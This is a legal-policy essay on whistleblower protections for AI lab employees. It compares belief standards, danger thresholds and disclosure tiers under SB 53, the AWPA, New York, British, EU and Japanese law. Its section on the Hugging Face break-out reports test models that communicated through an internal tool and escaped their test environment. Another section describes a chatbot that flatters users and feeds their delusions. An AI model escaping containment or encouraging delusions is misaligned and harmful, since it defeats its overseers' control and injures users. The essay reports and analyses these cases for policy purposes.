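This argument is right about a weakness in courts, but a stricter standard would make that weakness matter more. Under the "could" test, a judge has to decide whether the evaluator's reading of four runs falls within the range of competent opinion, while under a standard close to proof, the judge has to decide whether the fix works. A court that struggles with the first question will do worse on the second, which is harder and depends on evidence the company controls. Requiring corroboration avoids some of this but creates other problems. The log may be confidential material that the evaluator has no right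 to copy, and a second signature requires another person willing to risk a career.

A lenient belief standard also does less damage than the argument implies. Protecting a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The company can still release the model, and the regulator can still decide that the evaluator was wrong. Weak claims can still fail, and the one in *Nielsen* did so before trial. The Senate committee pointed out that federal employees get no hearing unless they first make non-frivolous allegations on every element of the claim, and that an agency still wins if it shows that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

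These replies don't fully deal with the engineer who objects to every release. She is sincere and well informed, and respected people share her view, so any belief standard that protects the evaluator will probably protect her too. A standard high enough to exclude her would exclude the evaluator first, because the evaluator is less sure about one fix than the engineer is about the whole field. But the evaluator, unlike the engineer, can point to a particular model, fault and date. A legislature that wants to treat them differently should do it by requiring the danger to be specific.

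## How serious the danger must be

A reasonable belief protects an employee only if it concerns something the statute covers. The laws and bills that matter most to AI lab staff use three danger thresholds: a violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to the public, and SB 53's catastrophic risk. A report can meet a threshold that sounds strict without meeting one that sounds looser.

### What the statutes require

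An employee can be protected for reporting a violation of law, however minor the violation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a report that lists the languages the model supports, among other things. An employee who reasonably believes that her company left out the list is protected if she tells the state attorney general. But if she reasonably believes that the model will seriously injure 40 members of the public, she has no such protection in California unless she can also point to a law the company is breaking.

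Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, in the copy that Ithaca College posts, protects employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe "is in violation of law, rule or regulation" or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until 2022, the law required both an actual violation and a danger. In a 1989 decision available on Leagle, a database of court rulings, a New York court held that a claim fails if the employee does not allege that the illegal activity endangered public health or safety, so someone who exposed a purely financial fraud had no claim.

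The AWPA, the U.S. Senate bill, covers violations of federal law. It also covers cases in which AI "may pose" a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety, and the employer has not responded properly. "May pose" is a slightly lower bar than New York's "poses", and New York's law does not mention national security. The bill sets an even lower bar for security lapses, covering any that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, with no minimum for likelihood or harm. An engineer who reports a badly configured server that might expose a model's weights would need to show much less than one who reports that the model might hurt people.

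SB 53 combines two thresholds. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is roughly New York's test, and the danger must be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

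- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

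LawAI points out that the list of causal routes leaves out cyberattacks, murders and thefts that a human directs a model to commit, however many people they hurt. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model that users could persuade to attack critical infrastructure, causing tens of millions of dollars of damage. This would probably fall outside the list because a human directs the attack, and the damage would be too small to qualify anyway. A lawyer could argue that a user who starts an AI agent and walks away is not supervising it, but no court has ruled on that. Ganz and Koch's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (AIWI, 2026) recommends protecting reports of danger whatever the causal route.

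The list is defensible because it shows companies which risks they should manage and spares the attorney general's office from handling complaints about every AI product. But the legislature had to guess in 2025 how AI might cause a disaster, and this clause does not protect an employee who discovers a way that legislators did not foresee.

### How courts read "substantial and specific"

The case law on this phrase comes mostly from disputes about federal employees. When Congress first adopted the phrase in 1978, a Senate committee gave examples of how it would apply. The law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was not doing enough for the environment.

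The leading case is that of Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief whose budget complaints the Merit Systems Protection Board had treated as a policy disagreement. In 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that the Baltimore-Washington Parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents there had increased. When the appeals court sent her case back to the Board in the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), it set out three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

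- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
- **Timing.** Harm expected immediately or in the near future counts for more than harm that may come much later.
- **Nature of the harm.** The court has to consider how bad the consequences could be.

The court treated likelihood and timing as bearing on whether a danger is specific, and the consequences as bearing on whether it is substantial.

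The Board ruled against Chambers again, but in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit reversed the misconduct charge based on her public remarks about security on the National Mall, in parks and on parkways. The parkway remark fits the factors well, because she named a road and a staffing shortfall, and accidents were already happening. But the court upheld three other charges, including one for disclosing budget deliberations to the same reporter. Protection for a warning doesn't necessarily cover everything else an employee reveals with it, so a lab employee who sends a regulator evidence of a dangerous fault could still be punished for attaching the company's product plans.

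In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit refused to protect a psychologist at a federal prison camp who had complained that the camp had no room for watching suicidal inmates. The court considered the harm too speculative, even though suicide is about as serious as harm can be and prisons have good reason to expect that some inmates will attempt it. The Board has similarly refused to protect reports of remote or ill-defined dangers that involve no particular person, place or thing.

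These decisions do not bind a New York court applying section 740, and a court applying the AWPA could distinguish them. Still, judges usually read a borrowed phrase in light of earlier cases, and lawyers for an AI company would cite *Herman*. Some drafters have avoided the problem by changing the wording. A 2025 Colorado bill that LawAI cites in an earlier commentary would have protected AI employees who report activities that "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security", without requiring the risk to be specific.

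### A reasonable belief about a probability

A risk is a probability of harm, so an employee who reports one must have a reasonable belief about how likely that harm is. She may be unsure both whether a fault exists and how much harm it would do.

The evaluator from the invented case is in that position. After 50 clean retests, she puts the chance that the fault persists at 13.5%. Suppose she thinks that a faulty model, once released, has a 1-in-200 chance of causing harm on SB 53's scale. Her overall estimate is then about 1 in 1,500:

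0.135 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0007

A court should ask whether a reasonable evaluator could put the chance that high, and then whether a chance of that size is "material". It could mistakenly count her doubts twice, which would leave almost no early warning protected. It might first hold that she did not really believe in the fault, since 13.5% is less than half, and then dismiss the harm as speculative even if the fault exists.

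SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for "material", and the evaluator's own estimate is uncertain. The 13.5% rests partly on test data, but the 1-in-200 figure is a judgment about events that have never happened. One competent colleague might say 1 in 20 and another 1 in 20,000. The overall estimate would then range from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 150,000.

The belief standard and the danger threshold can't be set independently. If the law protects any belief a reasonable evaluator *could* hold, an employee at the cautious end of that range can rely on her own estimate of the danger, which makes a demanding threshold easier to meet. If she must show that a reasonable evaluator *would* agree, she has to use an estimate near the middle of the range, and may not meet the same threshold.

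SB 53 also leaves the calculation to an employee who is deciding whether to risk her job, which is a lot to ask. LawAI notes that the Act does not require the company to report such a danger unless it has become a critical safety incident. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, describe the result as a heavy moral responsibility on employees to say what the risks are.

### A remote catastrophe and a near-certain injury

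Suppose one employee discovers a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will help cause 100,000 deaths, and another discovers that a model is almost certain to seriously injure 40 people. Neither company is taking action. The expected toll is 100 deaths in the first case and about 40 serious injuries in the second, so a legislature might want to hear about both dangers.

| Law | 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | Near-certain serious injury to 40 people |
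|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Protected only if the company is breaking a law | Protected only if the company is breaking a law |
| SB 53's danger clause | Probably protected, if the harm follows a listed route and a court accepts the risk as material | Not protected |
| New York section 740 | Uncertain, because a court may find the harm too improbable | Protected |
| AWPA | Uncertain, for the same reason | Protected |

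SB 53 requires harm to more than 50 people, however certain that harm is. An employee who knew that exactly 50 people would die tomorrow would not meet this threshold, which LawAI considers unprecedented. A model that injured 40 people in each of ten cities would also fall short, unless a court treated all ten events as a single incident.

The "substantial and specific" test has the opposite weakness. *Chambers* lets a court consider how bad the harm would be, so 100,000 deaths should count heavily, but it also excludes harm in improbable conditions. A judge could reasonably call a chance of 1 in 1,000 improbable. Yet the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designs to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A reactor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of meltdown each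 year would exceed that limit tenfold. It would be odd if an engineer who reported that reactor lost her protection because a meltdown was too unlikely.

Courts could avoid this by doing as engineers do: the greater the possible harm, the lower its probability must be to count as "improbable". The three factors don't prevent this reading, but an employee who has to decide today whether to report a danger cannot count on courts adopting it.

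### Chatbots that make users ill

Suppose an employee at a chatbot company compares two versions of its model and finds that the new one more often flatters users and agrees with their delusions. She believes it is making some users psychotic and many others dependent on it. If 100 million people use the new version each week and it triggers a psychotic episode in one in a million of them, it would harm about 100 people a week.

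SB 53's danger clause would not protect her report. A chatbot that talks someone into a delusion isn't helping to build a weapon or evading anyone's control, and its conduct would rarely amount to one of the listed crimes. LawAI's point about single incidents counts against her claim just as much, since the users fall ill separately, in different places and for partly different reasons. Thousands of people could die this way without it counting as a catastrophic risk under the law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* similarly criticises SB 53 for missing dangers such as harm to children's mental health.

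New York's threshold suits this case much better. The illness is serious, it is happening now, and she can name the product and the change that caused it. The company would dispute the cause, because some of these users would have become psychotic anyway. Comparing the rates of psychosis in the two versions would give her a strong case, which a handful of alarming transcripts would not. Dependence is harder to classify. A person who spends six hours a day with a chatbot and stops seeing friends is worse off, but a judge may not see a danger to public health until something worse happens.

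Under the AWPA, the company would cite whatever it had done in response. If it had added a pop-up suggesting a break, the two sides would dispute whether that was an appropriate response to psychosis.

In California, the employee's best chance of protection is to report a breach of some other law. For example, the state's 2025 statute on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported that her company had none. But much of what worries her may not break any rule.

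### A warning before the Hugging Face break-out

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had caused the break-in Hugging Face reported the week before, and that they had done so during cybersecurity tests. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The company had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. The report describes the models' actions as unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test problems.

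There had been warning signs. In May, AI agents in the test environment had used an internal software tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the same tool and caused an outage. The models then used a different, previously unknown flaw in the tool to get out of the test environment.

Suppose an engineer had gone to the California attorney general after the outage and warned that the test environment could not contain these models, and that the next failure might reach another company. The warning would have been specific and correct, and it would have come only a short time before the event. Yet it is hard to say that any of the three thresholds would have covered the warning.

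She would have struggled to name a violation. Hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break into a computer, and nobody at OpenAI intended to. No one had died or been injured, so SB 53 probably did not require the company to report the outage. Her best argument, like the evaluator's, would have been that the company broke a promise in its published framework, which has to cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight.

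She could easily have shown one of the causal routes that SB 53's danger clause requires, because an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has escaped its developer's control fits two of the three. Showing enough potential harm would have been harder. As far as anyone has disclosed, the intrusion killed nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. The Act covers risks as judged in advance, so the mild outcome would not have ruled out protection, but she would have had to explain how a similar escape could cause a disaster. If she had warned only of what actually happened, she probably would not have met the clause's standard.

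The "substantial and specific" test has the reverse problem. Her warning would have done well on likelihood and timing, because it concerned a known environment, a known group of models and a failure that had partly happened already. But a court might doubt that a break-in at a company that hosts AI models endangers public *health or safety*. If the AWPA had been law, its reference to national security would have helped, and its clause on security lapses might have too. That clause covers people acquiring AI technology rather than models breaking into other people's computers, but she could have argued that a gap wide enough for a model to get out might also let someone in to steal the technology.

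Such incidents have happened at more than one company. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced break-outs by its own models within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. A law for AI labs ought to cover warnings like the engineer's without requiring her to predict a much larger disaster. The simplest change would be to list loss of control over a model as a separate protected subject, with no minimum number of casualties.

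### A broken safety promise

Labs publish policies describing the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. An employee may find out that her company skipped a promised test before releasing a model. Without the results of that test, she may have no idea whether the model is dangerous.

SB 53 handles this disclosure better than the others. If the company is a large frontier developer, skipping the test violates state law and can cost it up to $1 million, and any employee can report the violation without estimating any harm.

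A framework that commits the company only to "appropriate testing" gives an employee little to report. The company can also change the framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so an employee may report a breach of a public version that her employer replaced two weeks earlier. The framework covers only catastrophic risk, so a report of a broken promise to protect teenagers from harmful chats would need another legal basis. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to publish a framework, but SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too. If such a company publishes a safety policy that it does not follow, publishing the policy may violate that ban.

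Under New York's law, breaking a company policy is not in itself a breach of "law, rule or regulation", so the employee would probably have to show a danger. The AWPA has the same gap because it covers only federal violations and SB 53 is state law, although a false public promise might count as a deceptive practice under federal consumer law. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends adding failures to follow internal safety and security protocols to the AWPA. In an earlier commentary, LawAI argued instead that protection should depend on how serious and likely the risk is.

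LawAI has a good reason for its view. If protection depends on company policy, an employer can reduce its exposure by promising less, and staff at the most careless lab end up with the least to report. But an employee can verify a broken promise by comparing two documents, and a statute can protect reports of broken promises as well as reports of danger with little downside. Where promises are also legally binding, as in California, companies have a further reason to keep them vague, but that drawback comes more from the binding rule than from the whistleblower protection.

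### The September 2026 resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in posts on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

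Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on them, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people reliably does what people intend.

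Coxon addressed the public, and most whistleblower laws protect that less readily than a report to the authorities. If he had instead sent the same words to the California attorney general while still employed, he would still have alleged no breach of law. But the harm he feared is as large as harm can be, and SB 53 lists a model escaping human control among the routes to harm. Anthropic's own head of alignment science put the risk above one in ten, so a lawyer could also argue that a reasonable expert could consider it material.

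The warning would fail because it is not specific. Coxon's posts, as reported, identified no model, test or decision, and the harm might be years away. He resembles the Environmental Protection Agency employee in the Senate committee's example much more than the nuclear engineer. SB 53's danger clause might also not protect him because he is a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. New York's law and the AWPA would protect more types of worker, but his warning might still not be specific enough.

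Whistleblower laws exist mainly to get hidden information to people who can use it. That is why a law protects the report of a missing language list but not a warning of human extinction, perverse as that may seem. An attorney general who read Coxon's posts would know that a well-placed person was frightened, but not what to inspect. The posts did have an effect as public argument. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters report, found that lawmakers' reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included several Republicans. Part of Hubinger's reply is closer to a disclosure, because the absence of a plan is a fact about the company.

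A general warning like this would have been reportable if the lab had publicly contradicted it. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a lab told the public that it was on track to control superintelligence while its own researchers were telling management the opposite, an employee could report the public statement as misleading. She could use that statement and the researchers' warnings as evidence, without having to prove anything about extinction.

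### Protecting a belief that disclosure lowers the risk

One proposal would avoid most of these difficulties. Hastings-Woodhouse's report considers how the U.S. government could safely run its own project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She wants the project's technical staff, including contractors, to be able to raise concerns. The defence authorisation act for 2013 already protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She expects this standard to work badly for AI because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to predict and experts' estimates differ widely. She therefore suggests also protecting staff who have a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident.

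Hastings-Woodhouse attributes the idea to H. Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (March 2025), which she describes as proposing a whistleblowing regime for AI. Her own version applies to a government project that does not exist, but a legislature could use the same wording in a law for private labs.

SB 53 requires the employee to show that the probability of a catastrophe if she stays silent is big enough to be material. Under the proposal, she needs only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make one less likely, which is often much easier to know. The evaluator's estimate of the probability of disaster could lie anywhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 150,000, but getting someone to fix the fault makes disaster less likely at every point in that range. The engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face break-out would also qualify easily.

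The reasonable-belief standard would not filter out many disclosures, because experts disagree about the effects of slowing a lab down. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and thinks that slowing a lab down makes extinction less likely could reasonably believe that any embarrassing or disruptive disclosure would help, such as a secret launch date, a training method or an executive's private messages. The researchers Coxon described think instead that if they stop, someone less careful will take the lead. Two employees could therefore each claim protection, one for a leak meant to slow the company down and the other for a leak meant to help it beat its competitors.

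Limiting who may receive a disclosure would prevent some of this damage, since a training method sent to the attorney general does far less harm than one sent to a rival lab. But officials would still receive many reports with no information about a hazard, and companies would find it hard to discipline anyone who could link a disclosure to a global catastrophe.

The proposal is also too narrow because it protects an employee only if she expects her report to do some good. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. An employee who knew this might report a real danger out of duty while doubting that anyone would act on it. Read literally, the proposal would leave her unprotected because the state lacks a clear mandate to act.

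A better version would protect an employee who reasonably believes that her information reveals a particular fault, decision or concealment that materially raises the chance of a catastrophe. She would not have to believe that disclosing it would help, so she would be protected even if she expected to be ignored. The evaluator and the engineer would qualify without having to show that disaster was likely or close. A secret launch date would usually fail the test, and so would Coxon's posts. Courts would still have to decide how large an increase is "material", but they could decide that by examining the reported fault, without first agreeing on the odds that AI will kill everyone.

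## Who receives the disclosure

In several countries, how much evidence an employee needs for legal protection depends on whom she tells. She needs the least to tell her employer, more to tell a regulator, and the most to tell a newspaper. Such laws are *tiered*. The AWPA instead applies one belief standard to every recipient on its list and gives no protection for going to anyone else.

### Britain

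Britain's tiers come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added a part on whistleblowing to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker who tells her employer, or tells a lawyer while getting legal advice, has to meet only the basic test of reasonable belief.

She can also go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has named for a particular subject. She must then also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information and any allegation in it are "substantially true".

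Requiring substantial truth makes careful wording more important. The evaluator in the invented case, who puts the chance that the fault persists at 13.5%, could tell a regulator about the four escapes and her remaining doubt, but she could not safely say that the fix has failed. A careful writer loses little under the stricter tier, but a hasty one could lose protection for a message that the law would have covered if she had sent it to her manager.

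Going further, to a journalist or a campaign group, takes more. As well as believing her information substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and one of these conditions must hold:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the company or the regulator.
- There is no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to disappear if she tells her employer.
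- She has already told her employer or the regulator substantially the same thing.

The evaluator has told her manager, so she meets the last condition, and the Act sets no waiting period. But a tribunal would consider whom she told next, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, and what her employer had done about her first report. The manager's assurance that engineers had fixed the fault would count against her if she called a newspaper the same afternoon.

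A separate rule for failures "of an exceptionally serious nature" lets a worker skip the earlier steps, although she must still believe her information is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably. The Act doesn't define the phrase or provide that a reasonable belief in the seriousness is enough, so a researcher who goes public because she fears a catastrophe risks a tribunal finding the failure less serious than she thought.

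### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires the same standard of belief, reasonable grounds, whoever receives the disclosure. An employee who goes straight to the authorities keeps her protection, although member states must encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the EU (2019) explained that internal reporting helps to resolve risks early and effectively.

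The directive sets further conditions for a whistleblower who wants to tell the public. Its article on *Public Disclosures* protects her if she has already reported to the authorities, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because the authorities are colluding with the company.

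An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases, and the evaluator's model is due for release in nine days. She can't wait to see whether the authority fails to act, so she would have to rely on the clause about imminent danger, which gives "a risk of irreversible damage" as an example. Her case would be stronger if the company planned to post the model's weights online, where nobody could recall them, than if it planned to run the model on its own servers and could switch it off.

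### Japan

Japan's lowest tier requires less evidence than Britain's. The *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), in Japanese Law Translation's English version with the 2025 amendments, requires only that an employee who tells her employer "consider" that a reportable fact has occurred or is about to. This is an honest-belief standard, although the Act denies protection to anyone with a wrongful purpose, such as harming others.

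To be protected when reporting to a government agency with power over the matter, an employee needs either reasonable grounds or an honest belief set out in a written statement. The statement must include her name and address, the details, her reasons for believing them and her reasons for thinking the agency should act. An earlier amendment added this second option, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Japanese law firm. An employee who uses it can't stay anonymous, but she can make up for weaker evidence by putting her name to a reasoned account, which probably deters careless reports without shutting out uncertain ones.

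She is protected when she tells anyone else, such as a journalist, only if she has reasonable grounds and one of six further circumstances applies. These include a well-founded fear of retaliation or of tampering with evidence, an imminent danger to someone's life or health, and 20 days passing without notice of an investigation after she reports to the company in writing. The recipient must be someone she needs to tell in order to prevent or limit the harm. The Act excludes anyone likely to damage the company's competitive position, so a leak to a rival lab would get no protection.

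The 2025 amendments took effect on 1 December 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 Guidelines Update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) notes. They left the tiers in place and strengthened the protections against retaliation at each one. If a company dismisses or disciplines a whistleblower within a year of her report, the law presumes that the report was the reason. According to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*, a company can now be fined up to 30 million yen for such retaliation, and individuals can go to prison. The amendments also protect freelancers and prohibit unjustified attempts to find out who made a report.

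This Act protects only reports of crimes and other breaches of listed laws ("reportable facts"). An engineer in Tokyo who reports a danger that breaks no law has no protection under it, no matter whom she tells.

### SB 53 and Lessig's objection

California's SB 53 has two belief standards, depending on who receives the report. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" when she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. To use it, a covered employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a breach of the Act. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

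The looser good-faith standard therefore applies only to reports made through the anonymous channel. An employee's message to her manager needs reasonable cause, just as a letter to the attorney general does. The good-faith clause requires the company to provide the channel, but the ban on retaliation is in a different clause, which requires reasonable cause. If the company worked out who had sent an honest but poorly founded report, the sender would lose her anonymity and might have no other protection. A court could hold that a "reasonable" process is one whose users aren't punished, and the Act calls for a liberal interpretation, but its text doesn't settle the point.

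SB 53's list of recipients for employee disclosures omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so. Section 1102.5 protects someone who tells the office about a violation, but not someone who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

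Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the 2024 open letter without charge, would have preferred a good-faith standard. In an interview for *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025), he called it a "much simpler standard for a techie to be able to rely upon" than one that requires them to act as a lawyer or a risk analyst. He worries that people who are unsure whether the law covers them will not come forward.

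He is right that an employee can judge her own honesty much more easily than she can predict what a court will find reasonable. But under a good-faith standard, she would still have to believe that the danger met the definition of catastrophic risk. The standard would also protect a colleague who writes to the attorney general about every new model without ever opening a test log. Whether that is a serious problem depends on how much harm a bad report does when it reaches the attorney general.

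| Law | Inside the company | Authorities | Press or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show a wrong | Also a reasonable belief that it is substantially true | Also no personal gain, reasonableness, and a prior report or another listed reason |
| EU directive | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds, plus official inaction, imminent danger or a good reason to avoid the authorities |
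| Japan | Honest belief | Reasonable grounds, or honest belief with a named written statement | Reasonable grounds, plus one of six circumstances |
| SB 53 | Reasonable cause, or good faith to use the anonymous channel | Reasonable cause | Not covered |
| AWPA | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Not covered |

### The cost of a wrong report

The case for tiers is that a mistaken report does more damage the further it spreads. If the evaluator is wrong and tells only her manager, an engineer loses an afternoon. If she tells a regulator, officials and company lawyers may lose weeks. If she tells a newspaper, the company's reputation suffers for a fault it has already fixed, and any secrets she included become permanently public.

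A little algebra makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *B* the benefit of a correct report, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *S* the cost of secrets that escape whether she is right or not. The report does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C* + *S*, which means:

*p* > (*C* + *S*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that *B* is 100. For a report to her manager, *C* might be 1 and *S* zero, so the evaluator would need only a 1% chance of being right. For a confidential report to a regulator, with *C* at 5 and *S* at 1, she would need about 6%. For a newspaper story, with both at 20, she would need 33%. At 13.5%, she should tell her manager and the regulator but not the newspaper. These numbers are invented, but wider audiences require a higher chance of being right whenever *C* and *S* rise with the audience. The same calculation supports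 Britain's rule for exceptionally serious failures, because if *B* were 1,000, a 4% chance would justify even the newspaper story.

At an AI lab, *S* can be very large. A report might reveal a training method worth a great deal to competitors, or security details that would help someone steal the company's model weights. The best evidence of a danger is sometimes dangerous to disclose. The most convincing proof that a model helps people make a pathogen is a transcript of the model doing it. If the evaluator explained exactly how her model got out of its test environment, she might reveal a flaw that attackers could use elsewhere.

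A whistleblower's greater certainty does not reduce *S*. A true report with a pathogen transcript attached can do more harm than a false one with no attachments, so a stricter belief standard is a poor way to protect secrets. Rules on what reports contain and how officials handle them protect secrets more directly. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing them on. A law could also withhold protection for sensitive details that the recipient didn't need to understand the danger. The evaluator would then be protected for reporting four escapes in 200 runs, but not for publishing the method.

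Supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether to protect disclosures to the public. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the bill, recommended protecting them where a company had handled a report badly, time was short or someone might destroy evidence, provided that the public interest justified any leak of company secrets. Although Koch runs AIWI, Ganz and Koch's 2026 guide advises against such protection because it would be "unprecedented in the US". That claim is too broad, since federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press, as Teresa Chambers did. It is more accurate for federal statutes that cover private companies.

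### When the company hears first

The weakness of a lenient internal tier is that it leads uncertain employees to report to the people with the most to lose. An executive who learns that an employee doubts a release can restrict her access to the logs, move her to another project or bring the release forward. Anonymity may not help much. If only three people ran the evaluation, the company can guess who wrote the report, and its systems probably record who opened which files.

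Delay can do as much harm as a hostile manager. SB 53 requires monthly updates, so if the model is due for release in nine days, the evaluator's first update could arrive three weeks after the release. Japan's 20-day deadline would also fall after the release. Deadlines like these are better suited to a fraud that has been going on for years.

This is a reason not to make employees report internally first, and neither SB 53 nor the EU directive requires it. An internal channel is still useful because the company holds the logs and can settle many doubts in an hour, which no regulator could do. Ganz and Koch recommend keeping the channel independent of executives and the legal team, ideally under the board's control. Under Japan's revised guidelines, as Baker McKenzie summarises them, companies should keep people with conflicts of interest away from reports.

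The figures in the algebra also suggest that the potential harm from a disclosure rises most between a confidential authority and the public, which is where the EU directive adds its extra conditions. The increase from company to regulator is smaller if the regulator can keep the disclosure confidential. Britain's "substantially true" test for disclosures to regulators is harder to justify on this reasoning, though it does little harm to an employee who states her uncertainty accurately.

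### Reporting danger as part of the job

Unlike most whistleblowers, an evaluator reports problems as part of her normal work. Lawyers call this *duty speech*, and Ganz and Koch warn that US states don't protect it consistently, which lets employers argue that safety researchers and red-teamers were merely doing their jobs.

One reason to exclude routine reports to a manager from protection is that an evaluator may send several worrying results a week. If each one is a protected disclosure, any dismissal will closely follow one of them, and that timing will help support a retaliation claim however bad her work was. This is why federal law requires extra proof of reprisal from government employees whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing.

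For AI labs the exclusion would be perverse, because it would remove protection from the people best placed to find a dangerous fault. The evaluator would not be protected for telling her manager about the four escapes, because that is her job, but she might be protected for telling the attorney general. Cautious employees would learn to report outside the lab first, which would work against the purpose of tiers. Without the exclusion, an employer could still defend its dismissal of a poor worker by showing that it would have dismissed the worker regardless of the disclosure.

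California's section 1102.5 protects an employee's disclosures even when making them is part of her job. SB 53's whistleblower clause has no such wording, and a company could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. That argument is weak, because the clause covers only employees with responsibility for serious safety risks and would protect very few internal reports if it excluded those made as part of the job. Still, adding the wording to SB 53 would have saved employees from having to win that argument in court.

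### Outside evaluators and safety institutes

Labs often have outside organisations test their models, and staff may trust those testers more than a state lawyer to understand a problem. Few laws list such testers as recipients of protected disclosures. Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA protects an employee who tells an independent evaluation company that her employer is hiding a fault. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

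The same problem can arise with government testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, but a report to it counts as a disclosure to a prescribed person only if the government has prescribed the institute for that subject. Otherwise, an employee may have to meet the tougher conditions for wider disclosure. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism that the AI Security Institute, despite its excellent technical capacity, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action.

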